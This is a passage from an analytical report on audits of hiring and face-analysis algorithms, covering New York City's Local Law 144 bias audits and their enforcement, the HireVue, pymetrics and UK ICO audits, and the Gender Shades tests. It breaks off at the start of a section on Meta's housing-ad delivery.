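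Just over half of the audits, 53 per cent, had at least one impact ratio below 0.80. This is consistent with the earlier 96 per cent because DCWP's categories produce up to 23 ratios per audit. If 4 per cent of all ratios were low and they fell at random, about 60 per cent of complete audits would contain at least one. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

Missing information was a bigger problem. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the people left out far outnumbered those counted. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how low each ratio could be if all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, as in the example of the 250 above. On that assumption, which they accept is unrealistic, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.80. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants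 had the same demographic mix as the others, the share fell to 28 per cent, which is still high enough that a good published ratio offers little reassurance.

Three-quarters of the reports used records of real applicants, and 16 per cent used "test data", which DCWP allows when there are too few real records. The agency sets no requirements for how auditors produce test data. In at least one audit, the applicants' scores came from a random-number function instead of the tool, so they would show little bias however biased the tool was. In another set of test data, every group had exactly the same selection rate.

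Gerchick and colleagues also found identical figures in different employers' reports. Reports on HireVue's hiring tools from JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington probably drew on the same underlying analyses. DCWP's rules on pooling data may well permit this, but it means someone applying to JetBlue cannot tell how much of the published result describes JetBlue's own hiring.

Some auditors did not follow the formula, which divides each group's selection rate by that of the most-selected group. No impact ratio should therefore exceed 1.00, but 54 per cent of the audits contained one that did. These auditors had used a different comparison group, in part because they disagreed about which groups to include. The choice of comparison group can change the apparent result. If three groups have selection rates of 50, 40 and 36 per cent, the third group's ratio is 0.72 against the first group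 but 0.90 against the second.

Companies nevertheless drew strong conclusions from these audits. One vendor wrote that its audit had ensured its screening features were "not influenced by any biases", although the public version did not give the number of applicants in each group. One auditor declared that tools had "passed", even where it lacked demographic data for the vast majority of applicants, and Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool. The law has no pass mark, so the auditor chooses the standard for a "pass", which a job seeker could easily mistake for certification by the city.

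### The State Comptroller's audit of enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller judged the enforcement system "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

DCWP relied mainly on complaints, so the Comptroller's staff tested the complaint line. They called 311, the city's general helpline, with questions and complaints about hiring tools, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. One caller was told to complain to the employer that was supposedly breaking the law, as Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report. (They work for DCI Consulting Group, which sells these bias audits and produced the ones with identical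 figures.)

Even a working helpline would probably receive few complaints. DCWP asks people who complain to give the name and type of the tool, but an applicant whose employer ignored the law may not know that a tool was used. The small number of complaints is therefore weak evidence of how many employers comply.

The Comptroller's staff also checked the 32 companies that DCWP had reviewed. DCWP had found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. No tribunal had ruled on these, and one company could account for several, but the gap is too wide for a few borderline cases to explain. DLA Piper reports that DCWP had not used its own formal enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office, which had relevant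 expertise.

The 32 companies came from Cornell University and American Civil Liberties Union lists of employers that had posted audits, so each had made at least some effort to comply. The review could find flaws in published audits, but it could not identify employers that had used a covered tool and published nothing, which is the more serious breach.

DCWP replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. The lack of evidence means little, because the agency had hardly looked for violations. It accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult technical experts, monitor whether employers renew their audits each year, and ask employers to demonstrate their tools where appropriate. It declined to study why it received so few complaints,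 set up a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or fully investigate the potential violations the Comptroller had identified.

Wright and colleagues write that the law gives DCWP no power to investigate without a complaint, while the Comptroller concluded that it allows proactive enforcement. DCWP would not need special powers for the simplest checks, though, because anyone can open an employer's careers page and see whether the audit is more than a year old.

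### Enforcement in 2026

Soon after the Comptroller's report, the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, appointed Sam Levine, who had led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, to lead the agency. By April, the law firm Gibson Dunn was advising companies to reassess their compliance (*New York City DCWP Adopts Aggressive Enforcement Posture Under New Leadership*, 2026). In October, Levine appeared at a city council hearing on AI, days after a speech emphasising the enforcement of existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.

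DCWP now has more money, more staff, and a new research and analytics division. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), published in November, names algorithmic decision-making as one of the agency's priorities and advises companies to list the automated hiring tools they use. But much of the activity it describes concerns prices, fees and subscriptions. In August, the Washington Legal Foundation (2026) selected major developments in AI employment law, and its selection for New York City was still the Comptroller's audit. It is unclear whether the tougher approach has led to any fines under Local Law 144.

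### Whether the audits changed any tools

The best evidence that audits change hiring software would be a record of an employer or vendor finding a low ratio, changing the software and measuring again. Gerchick and colleagues compared 2023 reports with their 2024 successors but could not identify a tool repaired because of an audit. Most audits did not give a version number, so a better ratio in 2024 could reflect new software, different applicants or a different selection of data. Some 2024 reports appeared to reuse data from the period their 2023 reports covered. Some employers and auditors also posted the new audit at the old web address, so only people who had saved a copy still had the earlier result.

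The researchers found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. Some of the other 12 employers or vendors may have dropped a tool after seeing its results and so no longer needed an audit, which would be an effect of the law. But a missing report doesn't show this, because an employer that kept its tool and ignored the law wouldn't have published one either. Some new reports may also have appeared after the search ended in November 2024.

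The law may have had effects that do not appear in any public document. Vendors know that customers and lawyers look for ratios above 0.80, so some may test and adjust their products before an outside auditor sees them. Employers may equally have given a tool's score slightly less weight to fall outside the law. Wright and colleagues conclude that researchers cannot tell whether the law has reduced employment discrimination, increased it or made it harder to monitor.

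Better records would help show whether the audits change anything. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit every audit to a public collection, keep old audits available, and identify the version of the tool and the dates of the data. Researchers could then compare the same tool before and after a change. They would still need the vendor's records to learn why it made the change. Local Law 144 does not require vendors to open their records or software to anyone, so that evidence has to come from audits that vendors agree to. New York City Council's *Local Law 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment decision tools and other algorithmic tools affect employees.

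## Audits of hiring software that vendors agreed to

HireVue and pymetrics, two American sellers of hiring software, each paid outsiders to audit them in 2020, three years before New York City began enforcing its law. In 2023 and 2024, several vendors let the UK's data protection regulator examine their tools. In all three cases, the auditors saw material that applicants never see, such as internal documents or source code. But each vendor had to agree to the audit, and HireVue and pymetrics also helped decide what the auditors would examine.

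### ORCAA's review of HireVue

HireVue sells software that records job applicants' interviews and scores their answers. It hired O'Neil Risk Consulting and Algorithmic Auditing (ORCAA), a consultancy led by Cathy O'Neil, who wrote *Weapons of Math Destruction*, to audit its software. ORCAA's *Description of Algorithmic Audit* (2020) covers one use of one product, a set of ready-made assessments for people early in their careers. The software scores candidates on eight qualities, such as adaptability, and ranks them. The highest-ranked candidates get an in-person interview, the lowest-ranked are rejected, and a human reviews the rest.

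ORCAA did not examine HireVue's custom assessments, which predict results that a client chooses, such as sales or performance reviews. This is a significant gap, because a model that learns from performance reviews can also learn the prejudices of the managers who wrote them. ORCAA did check whether the ready-made assessments gave candidates the scores that trained human reviewers or psychometric tests would have given them, and concluded that they did. Agreement with human reviewers doesn't show that the highest scorers do the job better. (HireVue also commissioned a separate audit of the psychology behind its assessments, which HireVue (2021) published that April.)

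ORCAA describes its method as "an extended conversation". It asked HireVue's staff, a client, a fairness researcher and groups representing minority and neurodivergent candidates how the software could fail them. It then sorted their concerns by importance and worked out with HireVue what to do about each. According to Brookings' *Auditing employment algorithms for discrimination*, ORCAA relied on HireVue's documents and did not itself analyse the company's data or test its models.

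Interviews can reveal problems that don't appear in a table of selection rates. For example, a candidate who finds the software off-putting and gives up halfway never receives a score. But ORCAA's conclusions about bias in the scores depended on HireVue's own tests.

HireVue's rule for those tests was fairly lenient with small samples. The company refused to release an assessment only if the gap between groups was both statistically significant and large, judged mainly by the four-fifths rule. For example, if 50 per cent of men and 35 per cent of women pass an assessment, the impact ratio is 0.70. With 400 people in each group, the gap is significant and HireVue would withhold the assessment. With 50 in each group, chance could easily explain the gap, so HireVue could release the assessment with advice not to use it to reject anyone. This is a reasonable way to handle uncertain data, but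 it works only if clients follow the advice.

### What HireVue changed

ORCAA's report lists 20 steps to deal with the concerns people raised, and gives the status of each.

| Status in December 2020 | Steps | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Done or begun before the audit | 6 | Testing scores for gaps between groups |
| Completed since the audit | 4 | Letting the software score very short answers |
| In progress | 5 | Studying how accents affect scores |
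| Planned | 5 | Surveying job seekers about their willingness to take the assessments |

At most four of the 20 steps were therefore completed changes that the audit could have caused. The best documented of these changed how HireVue's software handled short answers. The software had set aside about 5 per cent of videos for a human to score because they contained too little for it to assess. An analysis prompted by the audit found that this happened more often to some ethnic groups than to others, largely because minority candidates more often gave very short answers such as "I don't know". HireVue checked that its training data contained enough short answers, then let the software score them, and the gap in referrals to humans closed.

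This is a good record of a finding, its cause, a repair and a new measurement. But the measurement doesn't show whether minority candidates were better off. If the software gives "I don't know" a low score, some candidates whom a human would have let through may now be rejected, and the gap in referrals would still close. To find out, HireVue would have to compare how many people in each group advanced before and after the change.

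The table ORCAA published also gives the status of all 20 steps as HireVue reported it, and ORCAA states that it did not independently check this information.

### The end of facial analysis

Some of HireVue's older models scored candidates partly on how their faces moved. On January 12, 2021, HireVue published the audit and announced that it had dropped this feature from new assessments. Headlines such as Fortune's *HireVue drops facial monitoring amid A.I. algorithm audit* (2021) could lead readers to credit the audit with the change.

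The dates rule out the audit as the reason HireVue dropped facial analysis. HireVue discontinued the feature in March 2020, according to SHRM's *HireVue Discontinues Facial Analysis Screening*, and ORCAA started work in April. ORCAA's table also shows that the phase-out began before the audit. HireVue was still removing the feature from existing models in December, as each came up for its annual review. The audit might have sped up the removal, but nothing in ORCAA's report suggests that it did.

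*Industry leadership*, a post on HireVue's blog (Zuloaga, 2021), attributes the decision to internal research, which found that software had become so much better at analysing language that facial data added little to its predictions. EPIC (2021), a privacy group, points instead to public outcry and to its own complaint about HireVue to the Federal Trade Commission a year earlier. Both explanations may be right, since a complaint about a feature gives a company good reason to research whether the feature is needed.

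### Inside pymetrics' code

Pymetrics recommends job applicants based on how they play 12 short computer games. An employer's best performers in a particular job play the games first, and a model learns how their play differs from other people's. The model then identifies applicants who play like those employees. Pymetrics claimed that it tested every model against the four-fifths rule before release, using thousands of past players whose sex and race it knew, and that it never released a model that failed.

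This claim suits an audit well because the code either performs the test correctly or it doesn't. Researchers at Northeastern University signed a contract with pymetrics in March 2020 and did the audit that summer. The contract settled the scope, but the researchers did not tell pymetrics their specific questions or methods in advance. Wilson, Ghosh and colleagues, in *Building and Auditing Fair Algorithms*, list five questions:

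- Does the code apply the four-fifths rule correctly?
- Do the models use race or sex as inputs?
- Could a client get a biased model past the test by supplying doctored data?
- Could a mistake or misconduct by pymetrics' staff let a biased model through?
- Do assumptions in how pymetrics prepares its data distort the test?

Pymetrics supplied its source code, internal manuals and the records of seven completed projects, one of them with its full data. The researchers also watched an employee build and release a model, to confirm that the company used the code it had given them. Pymetrics had picked five of the projects at random from the previous six months. With a sample that small, even if all five followed the standard process, the share of projects that did not could be as high as about 45 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The audit is therefore much stronger evidence about pymetrics'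 standard code than about how often employees departed from it. The researchers make no claims about versions customised for particular clients.

Pymetrics paid for the audit through a grant to the university, and the researchers received all the money before they delivered their findings. They could publish bad results after giving pymetrics 30 days to fix any problem. Wilson's *Algorithm Audits* makes public the contract, the budget and a signed promise not to work for pymetrics' competitors. The code, data and manuals remained confidential. The public version of the final report, *Auditing the pymetrics Model Generation Process* by Wilson, Mislove and colleagues, omits a section on how pymetrics trains its models, at the company's request. Four pymetrics employees are coauthors of the academic paper, although it states that they did not alter the audit's methods or results.

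The code applied the four-fifths rule correctly and did not use race or sex to train the models. The researchers tried to get a biased model past the test by manipulating the data a client would supply, and failed. But they found that an employee could skip the test and upload a biased model, because the system that ran the finished models did not repeat the test. Pymetrics relied on a checklist of more than 100 questions and a review by a second employee to prevent this. Wilson and colleagues considered these safeguards reasonable.

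The researchers examined missing data most closely. When a player skipped part of a game, pymetrics filled the gap with the median value for all players. Some groups had more gaps than others, so this could have made those groups look more average than they were and hidden a disparity. The researchers filled the gaps in several other ways and retested one model, which still met the four-fifths rule at every cut-off up to the 80th percentile, including the 50th and 70th that pymetrics normally used. An employer who took only the top 10 per cent of applicants would not have the same assurance.

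The researchers concluded that pymetrics had passed the audit. Their paper describes no changes that pymetrics made as a result, so the audit was useful for confirming a claim rather than improving a product.

### What the pymetrics audit left out

The audit did not examine whether the games measure anything relevant to a job. The researchers explain that they were not qualified to judge this because they are computer scientists. Pymetrics showed them a confidential presentation of its own validation studies, and they encouraged the company to publish the results.

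The researchers had also agreed not to question the four-fifths rule itself or to test combinations of race and sex. Testing race and sex only separately can hide a serious disparity. Suppose a model passes 50 per cent of white men, white women and Black men, but only 35 per cent of Black women, and the four groups are the same size. The impact ratio is 0.85 for women overall and for Black people overall, so the model meets the four-fifths rule on both sex and race, even though the ratio for Black women is 0.70.

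Pymetrics had been interested in testing combinations of race and sex, but saw a risk of being challenged in court if it chose a less accurate model to meet a standard that regulators did not recognise. New York City has since required comparisons across these combinations. Harver, which now sells the pymetrics assessments, reports that a bias audit by BABL AI included them and found nearly equal chances of advancing. Harver concludes that its tools are "fair and unbiased", but similar selection rates cannot support such a broad claim.

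The Northeastern team could not directly check whether the past players in pymetrics' test resembled the people who would apply for a given job. A model might treat men and women equally among those players but not among applicants for a warehouse job. Pymetrics said it retested models on real applicants after release and replaced any that failed. This would be a good safeguard, but the audit did not cover the retests.

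### The Information Commissioner's audits

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, audited vendors of recruitment software between August 2023 and May 2024. The vendors took part voluntarily, but the ICO judged them against laws it can enforce, whereas pymetrics chose its own fairness standard. The audits covered tools that find, screen or assess candidates, but not generative AI or systems that infer emotions from video.

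The ICO's *AI tools in recruitment* (2024) reports that some tools guessed candidates' sex and ethnicity, often from their names. One company let recruiters filter candidates by these guesses. It had not tested its own tool for bias, and the outside firm it used had tested only artificial data. The company also promised to delete profiles after a year, but it restarted the year whenever it updated a profile, so it kept most of them indefinitely.

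Another company's privacy policy referred candidates to the recruiter's policy for details, and the recruiter's policy referred them back. The ICO's auditors found such problems by reading policies and technical documents and interviewing staff; a test of selection rates would not have found this one. The auditors did not run the software on test candidates, so their work is weaker evidence about how accurately or fairly the tools score people.

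The ICO was also more lenient about accuracy than some later accounts suggest. One vendor had launched a tool without formal accuracy tests because it was "at least better than random". The ICO noted that this tool gave only rough grades, which recruiters could correct, and wrote that being better than random would usually be too low a standard for software that makes decisions without a human. Technology's Legal Edge's *AI in recruitment* (2026), a law firm's commentary, incorrectly states that the ICO rejected this standard outright.

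Employers cannot use the report to avoid the worst tools, because the ICO didn't name the vendors. It called them "Organisation A" or "Organisation B", and the same letter appears to stand for different companies in different examples. However, the ICO published questions that employers can ask any vendor before buying.

### Recommendations accepted and recommendations carried out

The vendors accepted 97 per cent of the ICO's 296 recommendations, partly accepted the other 3 per cent and rejected none. Their willingness to cooperate is unsurprising, since the ICO can also take enforcement action. These figures don't measure how many recommendations the vendors carried out.

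The ICO's accounts of whether the audited organisations carried out its recommendations differ. In its news release, the ICO (2024) said it had followed up with the organisations and confirmed that they had implemented its recommended actions. But the full report, published the same day, describes follow-up only with "certain organisations" that had significant outstanding risks. The ICO reviewed evidence from these organisations and confirmed that they had "undertaken work towards implementing" the recommendations. One audited company, quoted in the news release, said it was still "actively working to implement" the agreed actions.

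The report's version is more credible because it is more specific and fits what the company wrote. It is evidence that the ICO checked progress on some of the most serious problems, but not that vendors had completed all 296 actions.

The company that kept restarting its one-year retention period could accept the recommendation in an email, write a new deletion policy and still keep the old profiles. Only a search of its database would show whether it had deleted them. The ICO does not report how many recommendations reached each of these stages. Its examples of good practice describe what auditors found during their visits rather than what vendors changed afterwards.

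The ICO planned a webinar for January 2025 and further work with employers that use the tools. In June 2026, Technology's Legal Edge still based its advice to vendors on the 2024 findings and mentioned no later check on the audited companies. The public evidence of change therefore comes mainly from the ICO's two statements from November 2024.

### The charge of audit washing

Companies can use a weak audit to look responsible without doing much. Goodman and Tréhu call this "audit washing" in *AI Audit-Washing and Accountability* (German Marshall Fund, 2022). They argue that an inadequate audit, or one without clear standards, gives false assurance and may excuse the harm it should prevent. As a precedent, they cite a privacy assessment that suggested Google had complied perfectly, although courts had ruled against Google's services several times during the period the assessment covered.

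They cite HireVue as an example and call ORCAA's work a "second-party" audit because HireVue hired the consultancy, though under ISO/IEC's definitions a paid auditor can still be a third party. They note that critics questioned ORCAA's independence and the audit's scope, and that the public could read the results only after signing a nondisclosure agreement.

HireVue's publicity largely supports the charge. ORCAA had written that it encouraged HireVue to choose a difficult use case, and that the one it examined was "not necessarily common or representative" of HireVue's business. HireVue's (2021) press release called it "a representative use case". The release also quoted ORCAA as finding that "[HireVue] assessments work as advertised" on fairness and bias. ORCAA's sentence begins "The assessments", meaning the ready-made ones. HireVue replaced "The" with its own name, which made the finding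 appear to cover its custom assessments too.

ORCAA deserves some of the blame. It stated the limits of its work clearly at the start of the report, but it also wrote that HireVue "ensures that every assessment complies" with the main legal standard on race, ethnicity, sex and age. ORCAA could not establish this by reviewing documents about one use. It ended by praising HireVue for volunteering, which is fair but awkward coming from a paid auditor.

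The evidence supports the criticism that HireVue exaggerated a limited audit and made it hard for readers to check. The more serious accusation, that the audit concealed a biased product, is unproven, because nobody has shown that the assessments ORCAA examined were biased. HireVue also found and addressed the difference in how often its software set aside candidates' answers, so it is unfair to say the company did nothing.

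Defenders of narrow audits can reply that a limited audit is still informative if its scope is public. Brookings harshly criticizes HireVue but accepts that the audit produced slightly more transparency than a private review would have, and may have led to improvements. For instance, ORCAA's report disclosed that some groups of candidates seemed more likely to quit an assessment partway through, which outsiders could hardly have discovered.

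This defence works well for pymetrics. Its audit was narrow too, but the researchers published a long list of what they had not examined, so an employer who reads it knows which questions remain. The defence works less well for HireVue because, under the nondisclosure agreement, most people who saw the press release could not learn the audit's limits. HireVue's website now hosts ORCAA's report, so readers can compare it with the press release, but a correct account of an audit's scope is most useful when it appears alongside the publicity.

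Brookings proposes standards that would make exaggeration harder. Auditors should examine a representative sample of models, have direct access to data, code or models, and receive payment before they deliver results. They should generally not assume the company is acting in good faith. ORCAA's review would fall well short of these standards, and Brookings suggests it might count as a case study rather than an audit. The pymetrics audit would meet them much better, although its researchers assumed good faith.

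Stricter standards could also discourage vendors from volunteering for audits. Amazon found that its own résumé-screening tool was biased against women and eventually shut it down, but the public learned of this only when Reuters reported it a few years later. Amazon could keep the result private because it had done the testing itself. Vendors have much less control over whether bad results become public when outsiders can test their products without permission.

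## Public tests of commercial face-analysis systems

In 2017 software developers could send a photograph of a face to a service run by Microsoft, IBM or the Chinese company Megvii and get back a guess at the person's sex. Two researchers tested these services as ordinary customers, which did not require the vendors' consent, and named the companies in their published results. A second test 15 months after the first found far fewer errors. This is the best-known measured improvement after an outside audit of AI. The products are long out of date, but few later audits have produced such a clear before-and-after comparison.

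### The Gender Shades test

Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, told the US Congress that she began studying face-analysis software after it failed to detect her dark-skinned face until she put on a white mask (*Written Testimony of Joy Buolamwini*, 2019). Existing collections of test photographs could easily hide such failures. In two that she examined with Timnit Gebru, 80 and 86 per cent of the people had lighter skin and only 4 and 7 per cent were darker-skinned women, so a product could do badly on those women and still get an excellent overall score.

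For *Gender Shades* (2018), Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced collection of photos from the official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose countries where women held a large share of seats and where most people had either fairly dark or fairly light skin. A dermatologist made the final decision on each person's skin type, using a six-point scale designed to judge skin cancer risk. The researchers counted the three lightest types as "lighter" and the other three as "darker", and judged sex from names, titles and appearance. The collection included 271 darker-skinned women, about 21 per cent of the total.

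In April and May 2017 they ran the portraits through the three services, including Megvii's Face++. Overall accuracy ranged from 88 to 94 per cent, which a vendor could have presented as good enough to sell. But the services misclassified between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women, and at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men. IBM had the widest gap between these two groups, at 34.4 percentage points. Random guessing between the two possible answers would have been wrong half the time. Error rates for the other two groups fell mostly in between, at 0.7 to 12.0 per cent for darker-skinned men and 1.7 to 7.1 per cent for lighter-skinned women.

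(The paper describes its error rates as one minus the "positive predictive value", which would be the share of wrong answers among the faces that a service called female. The published figures fit together only if they mean the share of women whom the service called male, and the follow-up study uses that definition.)

Buolamwini and Gebru tested whether photo quality explained the gap, because the European portraits tended to be sharper than the African ones. They looked at South Africa alone, which had clear, evenly lit portraits of people with a wide range of skin types. The services still misclassified 24 to 36 per cent of darker-skinned women there, and almost no lighter-skinned people. The researchers were more cautious about the underlying cause, suggesting that skin colour might matter less than face shapes or hairstyles that were underrepresented in the companies' training data.

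The audit was not entirely independent, because Gebru worked at Microsoft Research and Microsoft's system had the lowest error rates. But the paper describes the test in enough detail for a sceptic to rebuild it.

### The second test

The researchers sent their results to the three companies on December 19, 2017, without naming any of them in the text. The companies were named publicly the following February, first in the New York Times and then at a conference. Computer security researchers use a similar procedure, giving a company some time to repair a flaw before the public hears about it. Naming three competitors at once also put each under pressure not to be the last to respond.

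IBM released a new version 66 days after receiving the results. Microsoft took 189 days, and Face++ released its update a day after Microsoft's. Microsoft announced its new version in late June, as Corbett and Vanian (2018) reported in *Microsoft Improves Biased Facial Recognition Technology*. *Actionable Auditing* (Raji and Buolamwini, 2019) tested all three companies again on August 21, 2018, using the same portraits. It added Amazon and a small face-recognition firm, Kairos, neither of which the first study had tested or named.

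| Company | Error, darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error, darker-skinned women, 2018 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2017 | Error, lighter-skinned men, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 34.5% | 4.1% | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| IBM | 34.7% | 17.0% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Amazon | Not tested | 31.4% | Not tested | 0.0% |
| Kairos | Not tested | 22.5% | Not tested | 0.0% |

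Microsoft's errors on the 271 darker-skinned women fell from about 56 to about 4. Darker-skinned women still had the highest error rate at every company, but the improvement did not come from worse results for other groups, and total errors fell at all three named companies.

The Mercury News' *Less biased facial recognition?* (2018) reported IBM's statement that it had cut its error rate nearly tenfold. IBM had rebuilt the parliamentary test and measured an error rate of 3.5 per cent for darker-skinned women, whereas Raji and Buolamwini found 17 per cent six months later. The results differed mainly because IBM counted only answers in which its software was at least 99 per cent confident. Buolamwini and Gebru had already found that IBM's software was least confident about darker-skinned women, so this rule removed many of the hardest cases. The resulting error rate would be a fair measure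 for customers who discard every uncertain answer, but it is of little use to anyone else.

The researchers left out any photograph in which the software found no face. As a result, a product that failed more often to detect dark-skinned faces, which was Buolamwini's original complaint, would not have scored any worse.

### Whether the test caused the improvement

There is good evidence that the audit led to the improvements. IBM and Microsoft both referred to Gender Shades when they announced their new versions, and accuracy improved most for the group that the study had singled out. Raji and Buolamwini reused the same portraits, so an easier sample cannot explain the change.

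The companies might have released better versions in 2018 even if nobody had tested their systems. IBM's speed suggests that it took the results seriously, but 66 days is a short time to gather data, retrain a model and release it, so some of the work may already have been under way.

Amazon and Kairos, which the audit did not name, offer a rough comparison. The named companies' average error rate for darker-skinned women fell from 30 to 7.5 per cent, while Amazon and Kairos averaged 27 per cent in August 2018. Nobody measured those two in 2017, so the size of the audit's effect is unknown. If they had also averaged 27 per cent in 2017, the natural estimate is that the audit reduced the named companies' error rate by about 22 percentage points. If they had averaged 40 per cent, they improved by 13 points without being named, and the estimate drops to about 9.

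Even with a baseline, two companies would be a weak comparison group, especially since the researchers chose them for specific reasons. They chose Kairos because it had responded publicly to Gender Shades, and Amazon because it was promoting its face recognition to the police. If Gender Shades had already prompted Kairos to start improving its software, the comparison would understate its effect.

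The audit very likely caused some of the improvement, since two of the three companies more or less said so. It is less certain that the audit caused most of it.

### Tuning to a published test

A published test can lose its value as a measurement, because a company that knows which examples an auditor will use can get better at those without getting better at anything else. Suppose Fernhill's program misses 18 of 300 urgent messages in an audit, and the auditor publishes the messages. Fernhill's engineers add the 18 to their training data, and at the re-audit the program catches all 300, although it still misses 6 per cent of new messages. Even engineers with no intent to cheat will get a somewhat inflated score if they try ten versions of a program and keep the one that does best on a known test.

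The researchers did not publish their labelled collection or give it to any company before the second test. But the paper named the six parliaments, whose portraits were on public websites, and IBM showed that a company could rebuild the test from them. No evidence has emerged that any company trained its software on the portraits. The software may still have improved much less on ordinary snapshots than on well-lit official portraits, a difference the second test could not detect.

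Testing new faces alongside the old ones would help show whether a company had tuned its system to the original portraits. If its error rate had fallen to 2 per cent on those portraits but only to 10 per cent on similar portraits from other parliaments, tuning would be the obvious explanation. Raji and Buolamwini recommended tests on a separate balanced collection, but their own second test used only the original one. An auditor can also keep the test images secret, though outsiders then can't check whether the auditor labelled them correctly.

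Companies can also concentrate on the task that an auditor chose. Guessing a person's sex is a different task from deciding whether two photographs show the same person, so a better gender classifier would not prevent false matches. The second task is closer to what police want from the technology. In 2019 NIST tested 189 face-recognition algorithms on it and found that false matches were 10 to 100 times more common for Asian and African American faces than for white ones, depending on the algorithm.

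### Accuracy and whether to use the product

A program that can only answer "male" or "female" will always be wrong about non-binary people, whatever its error rate on this test. *Fairness through Feedback* (2025) cites research which found that commercial services were also consistently less accurate for transgender people. The parliamentary test could not detect this because the researchers sorted everyone into two sexes by name and appearance.

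Greater accuracy can even make some uses worse. Buolamwini warned Congress in May 2019 that software able to determine traits such as skin type could help the police single people out for unjustified stops, and she asked for a moratorium on police use of face recognition. IBM responded to criticism of its software by assembling a more diverse collection of faces, but it took them from photographs that people had posted on Flickr without knowing they would be used this way. Raji and Buolamwini's second test counted only errors, so it could not detect this kind of harm.

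The companies initially kept selling face analysis. Responding to a separate test by the American Civil Liberties Union, Amazon argued that new technology should not be outlawed just because some people might abuse it. Microsoft and IBM supported some regulation. In May 2019, San Francisco banned its city agencies from using face recognition, and several other cities followed.

In June 2020, during protests over racial equality across the United States, IBM shut down its face-recognition service and left the market. Amazon suspended police use of its product for at least a year, and Microsoft said it would not sell face recognition to the police until Congress regulated the technology.

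Gender Shades probably contributed to these decisions, because campaigners had been citing it for two years, including in a letter from Amazon's shareholders, but the protests were the more immediate cause. The decisions also didn't match the companies' error rates. By 2018 Microsoft had almost eliminated its errors on darker-skinned women, while Amazon was still misclassifying nearly a third of these women, yet both companies restricted sales to the police within the same month. By then the dispute was mainly about what police should be allowed to do with the software.

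### Whether the case is typical

Most academic audits have no such visible result. In *AI auditing* (2024), Birhane, Steed and colleagues examined 341 audit studies and related papers published at academic conferences between 2018 and 2022, along with audits by journalists, campaigners, governments, law firms, consultancies and companies. They conclude that only some audits lead to the changes the auditors want. They describe the effects of academic audits as "often unclear" and treat Gender Shades as an exception. Academic audits seldom demand a particular change, and only 14 per cent of studies that tested products, models or algorithms use the word "accountability" in their abstracts.

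Birhane and colleagues consider journalists the most effective auditors. One investigation led to the abolition of a liver transplant allocation algorithm that favoured rich patients in cities. Legal campaigners also did well. The American Civil Liberties Union won an injunction in Idaho against welfare cuts that an algorithm had set for people with developmental disabilities, and Foxglove, a British nonprofit, stopped the Home Office from using an algorithm to sort visa applications. These groups usually named a target, asked for something specific and publicized their work. Buolamwini and Gebru named their targets and publicized their findings, and although they didn't ask for a specific change, the remedy was obvious from their results.

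The ranking of auditors deserves some caution because the samples were chosen differently. The academic sample includes every qualifying paper the researchers found, while the journalism sample consists of work by two prominent outlets, ProPublica and The Markup. Ordinary newspaper stories about algorithms might look no more effective than the academic papers. The researchers judged effects from audit reports and news coverage, and do not report how many of the 341 papers led to a change. They also discuss the end of HireVue's facial analysis as part of the aftermath of ORCAA's audit, although the dates rule out the audit as the cause. Raji, who ran the second face-analysis test, co-wrote the review.

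*Outsider Oversight* (2022) is more optimistic about outside audits and cites the moratoriums, lawsuits and product recalls that followed some of them. The two positions are compatible, since even a long list of successes does not show how many audits failed.

Later work has mostly added examples of outside scrutiny leading to change. *Can AI be Auditable?* (2025) reports that Twitter stopped cropping most photographs automatically after users noticed in 2020 that its software often favoured white faces over Black ones. It also describes an audit of the algorithm that the Dutch student grants agency used from 2012 to 2023 to select students for checks. The agency gave outside auditors its data, they found that the algorithm discriminated, and the affected students obtained redress. According to the University of Michigan, *Auditing AI*, a 2026 book by a group of researchers and advocates,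 highlights audits that led to changes in government policy and corporate practice. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), a study of bias in AI-generated images, still cites the 2018 retest as its evidence that public tests can lead companies to improve their products.

None of these works follows a complete set of audits to find what share changed anything. That would require repeating every test a year or two later.

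Most audits are still one-off evaluations, even of systems that change often and without notice, according to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025). Few would be as easy to repeat as Gender Shades, because Buolamwini and Gebru had a fixed set of portraits and a simple answer to compare with each one. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) describes an attempt to repeat earlier audits of TikTok's video recommendations without these advantages. The published code was incomplete, the site's layout changed during the work, and some of the original topics had disappeared from the platform. Even audits that started a few days apart could give different results because different videos had become popular. An outsider who measures less bias in such a system the second time cannot easily tell whether the company repaired anything.

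## Independent verification of Meta's ad delivery after a legal settlement

Microsoft and IBM improved their face-analysis software without a legal order, but Meta changed how it delivers housing ads under a settlement with the US Justice Department that a court approved in June 2022. The two sides agreed on numerical targets, and an outside firm checked every four months whether Meta had met them. Independent researchers later tested the same system by buying ads, which provides a measurement Meta did not control to compare with the official verification.

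### How delivery can skew without biased targeting

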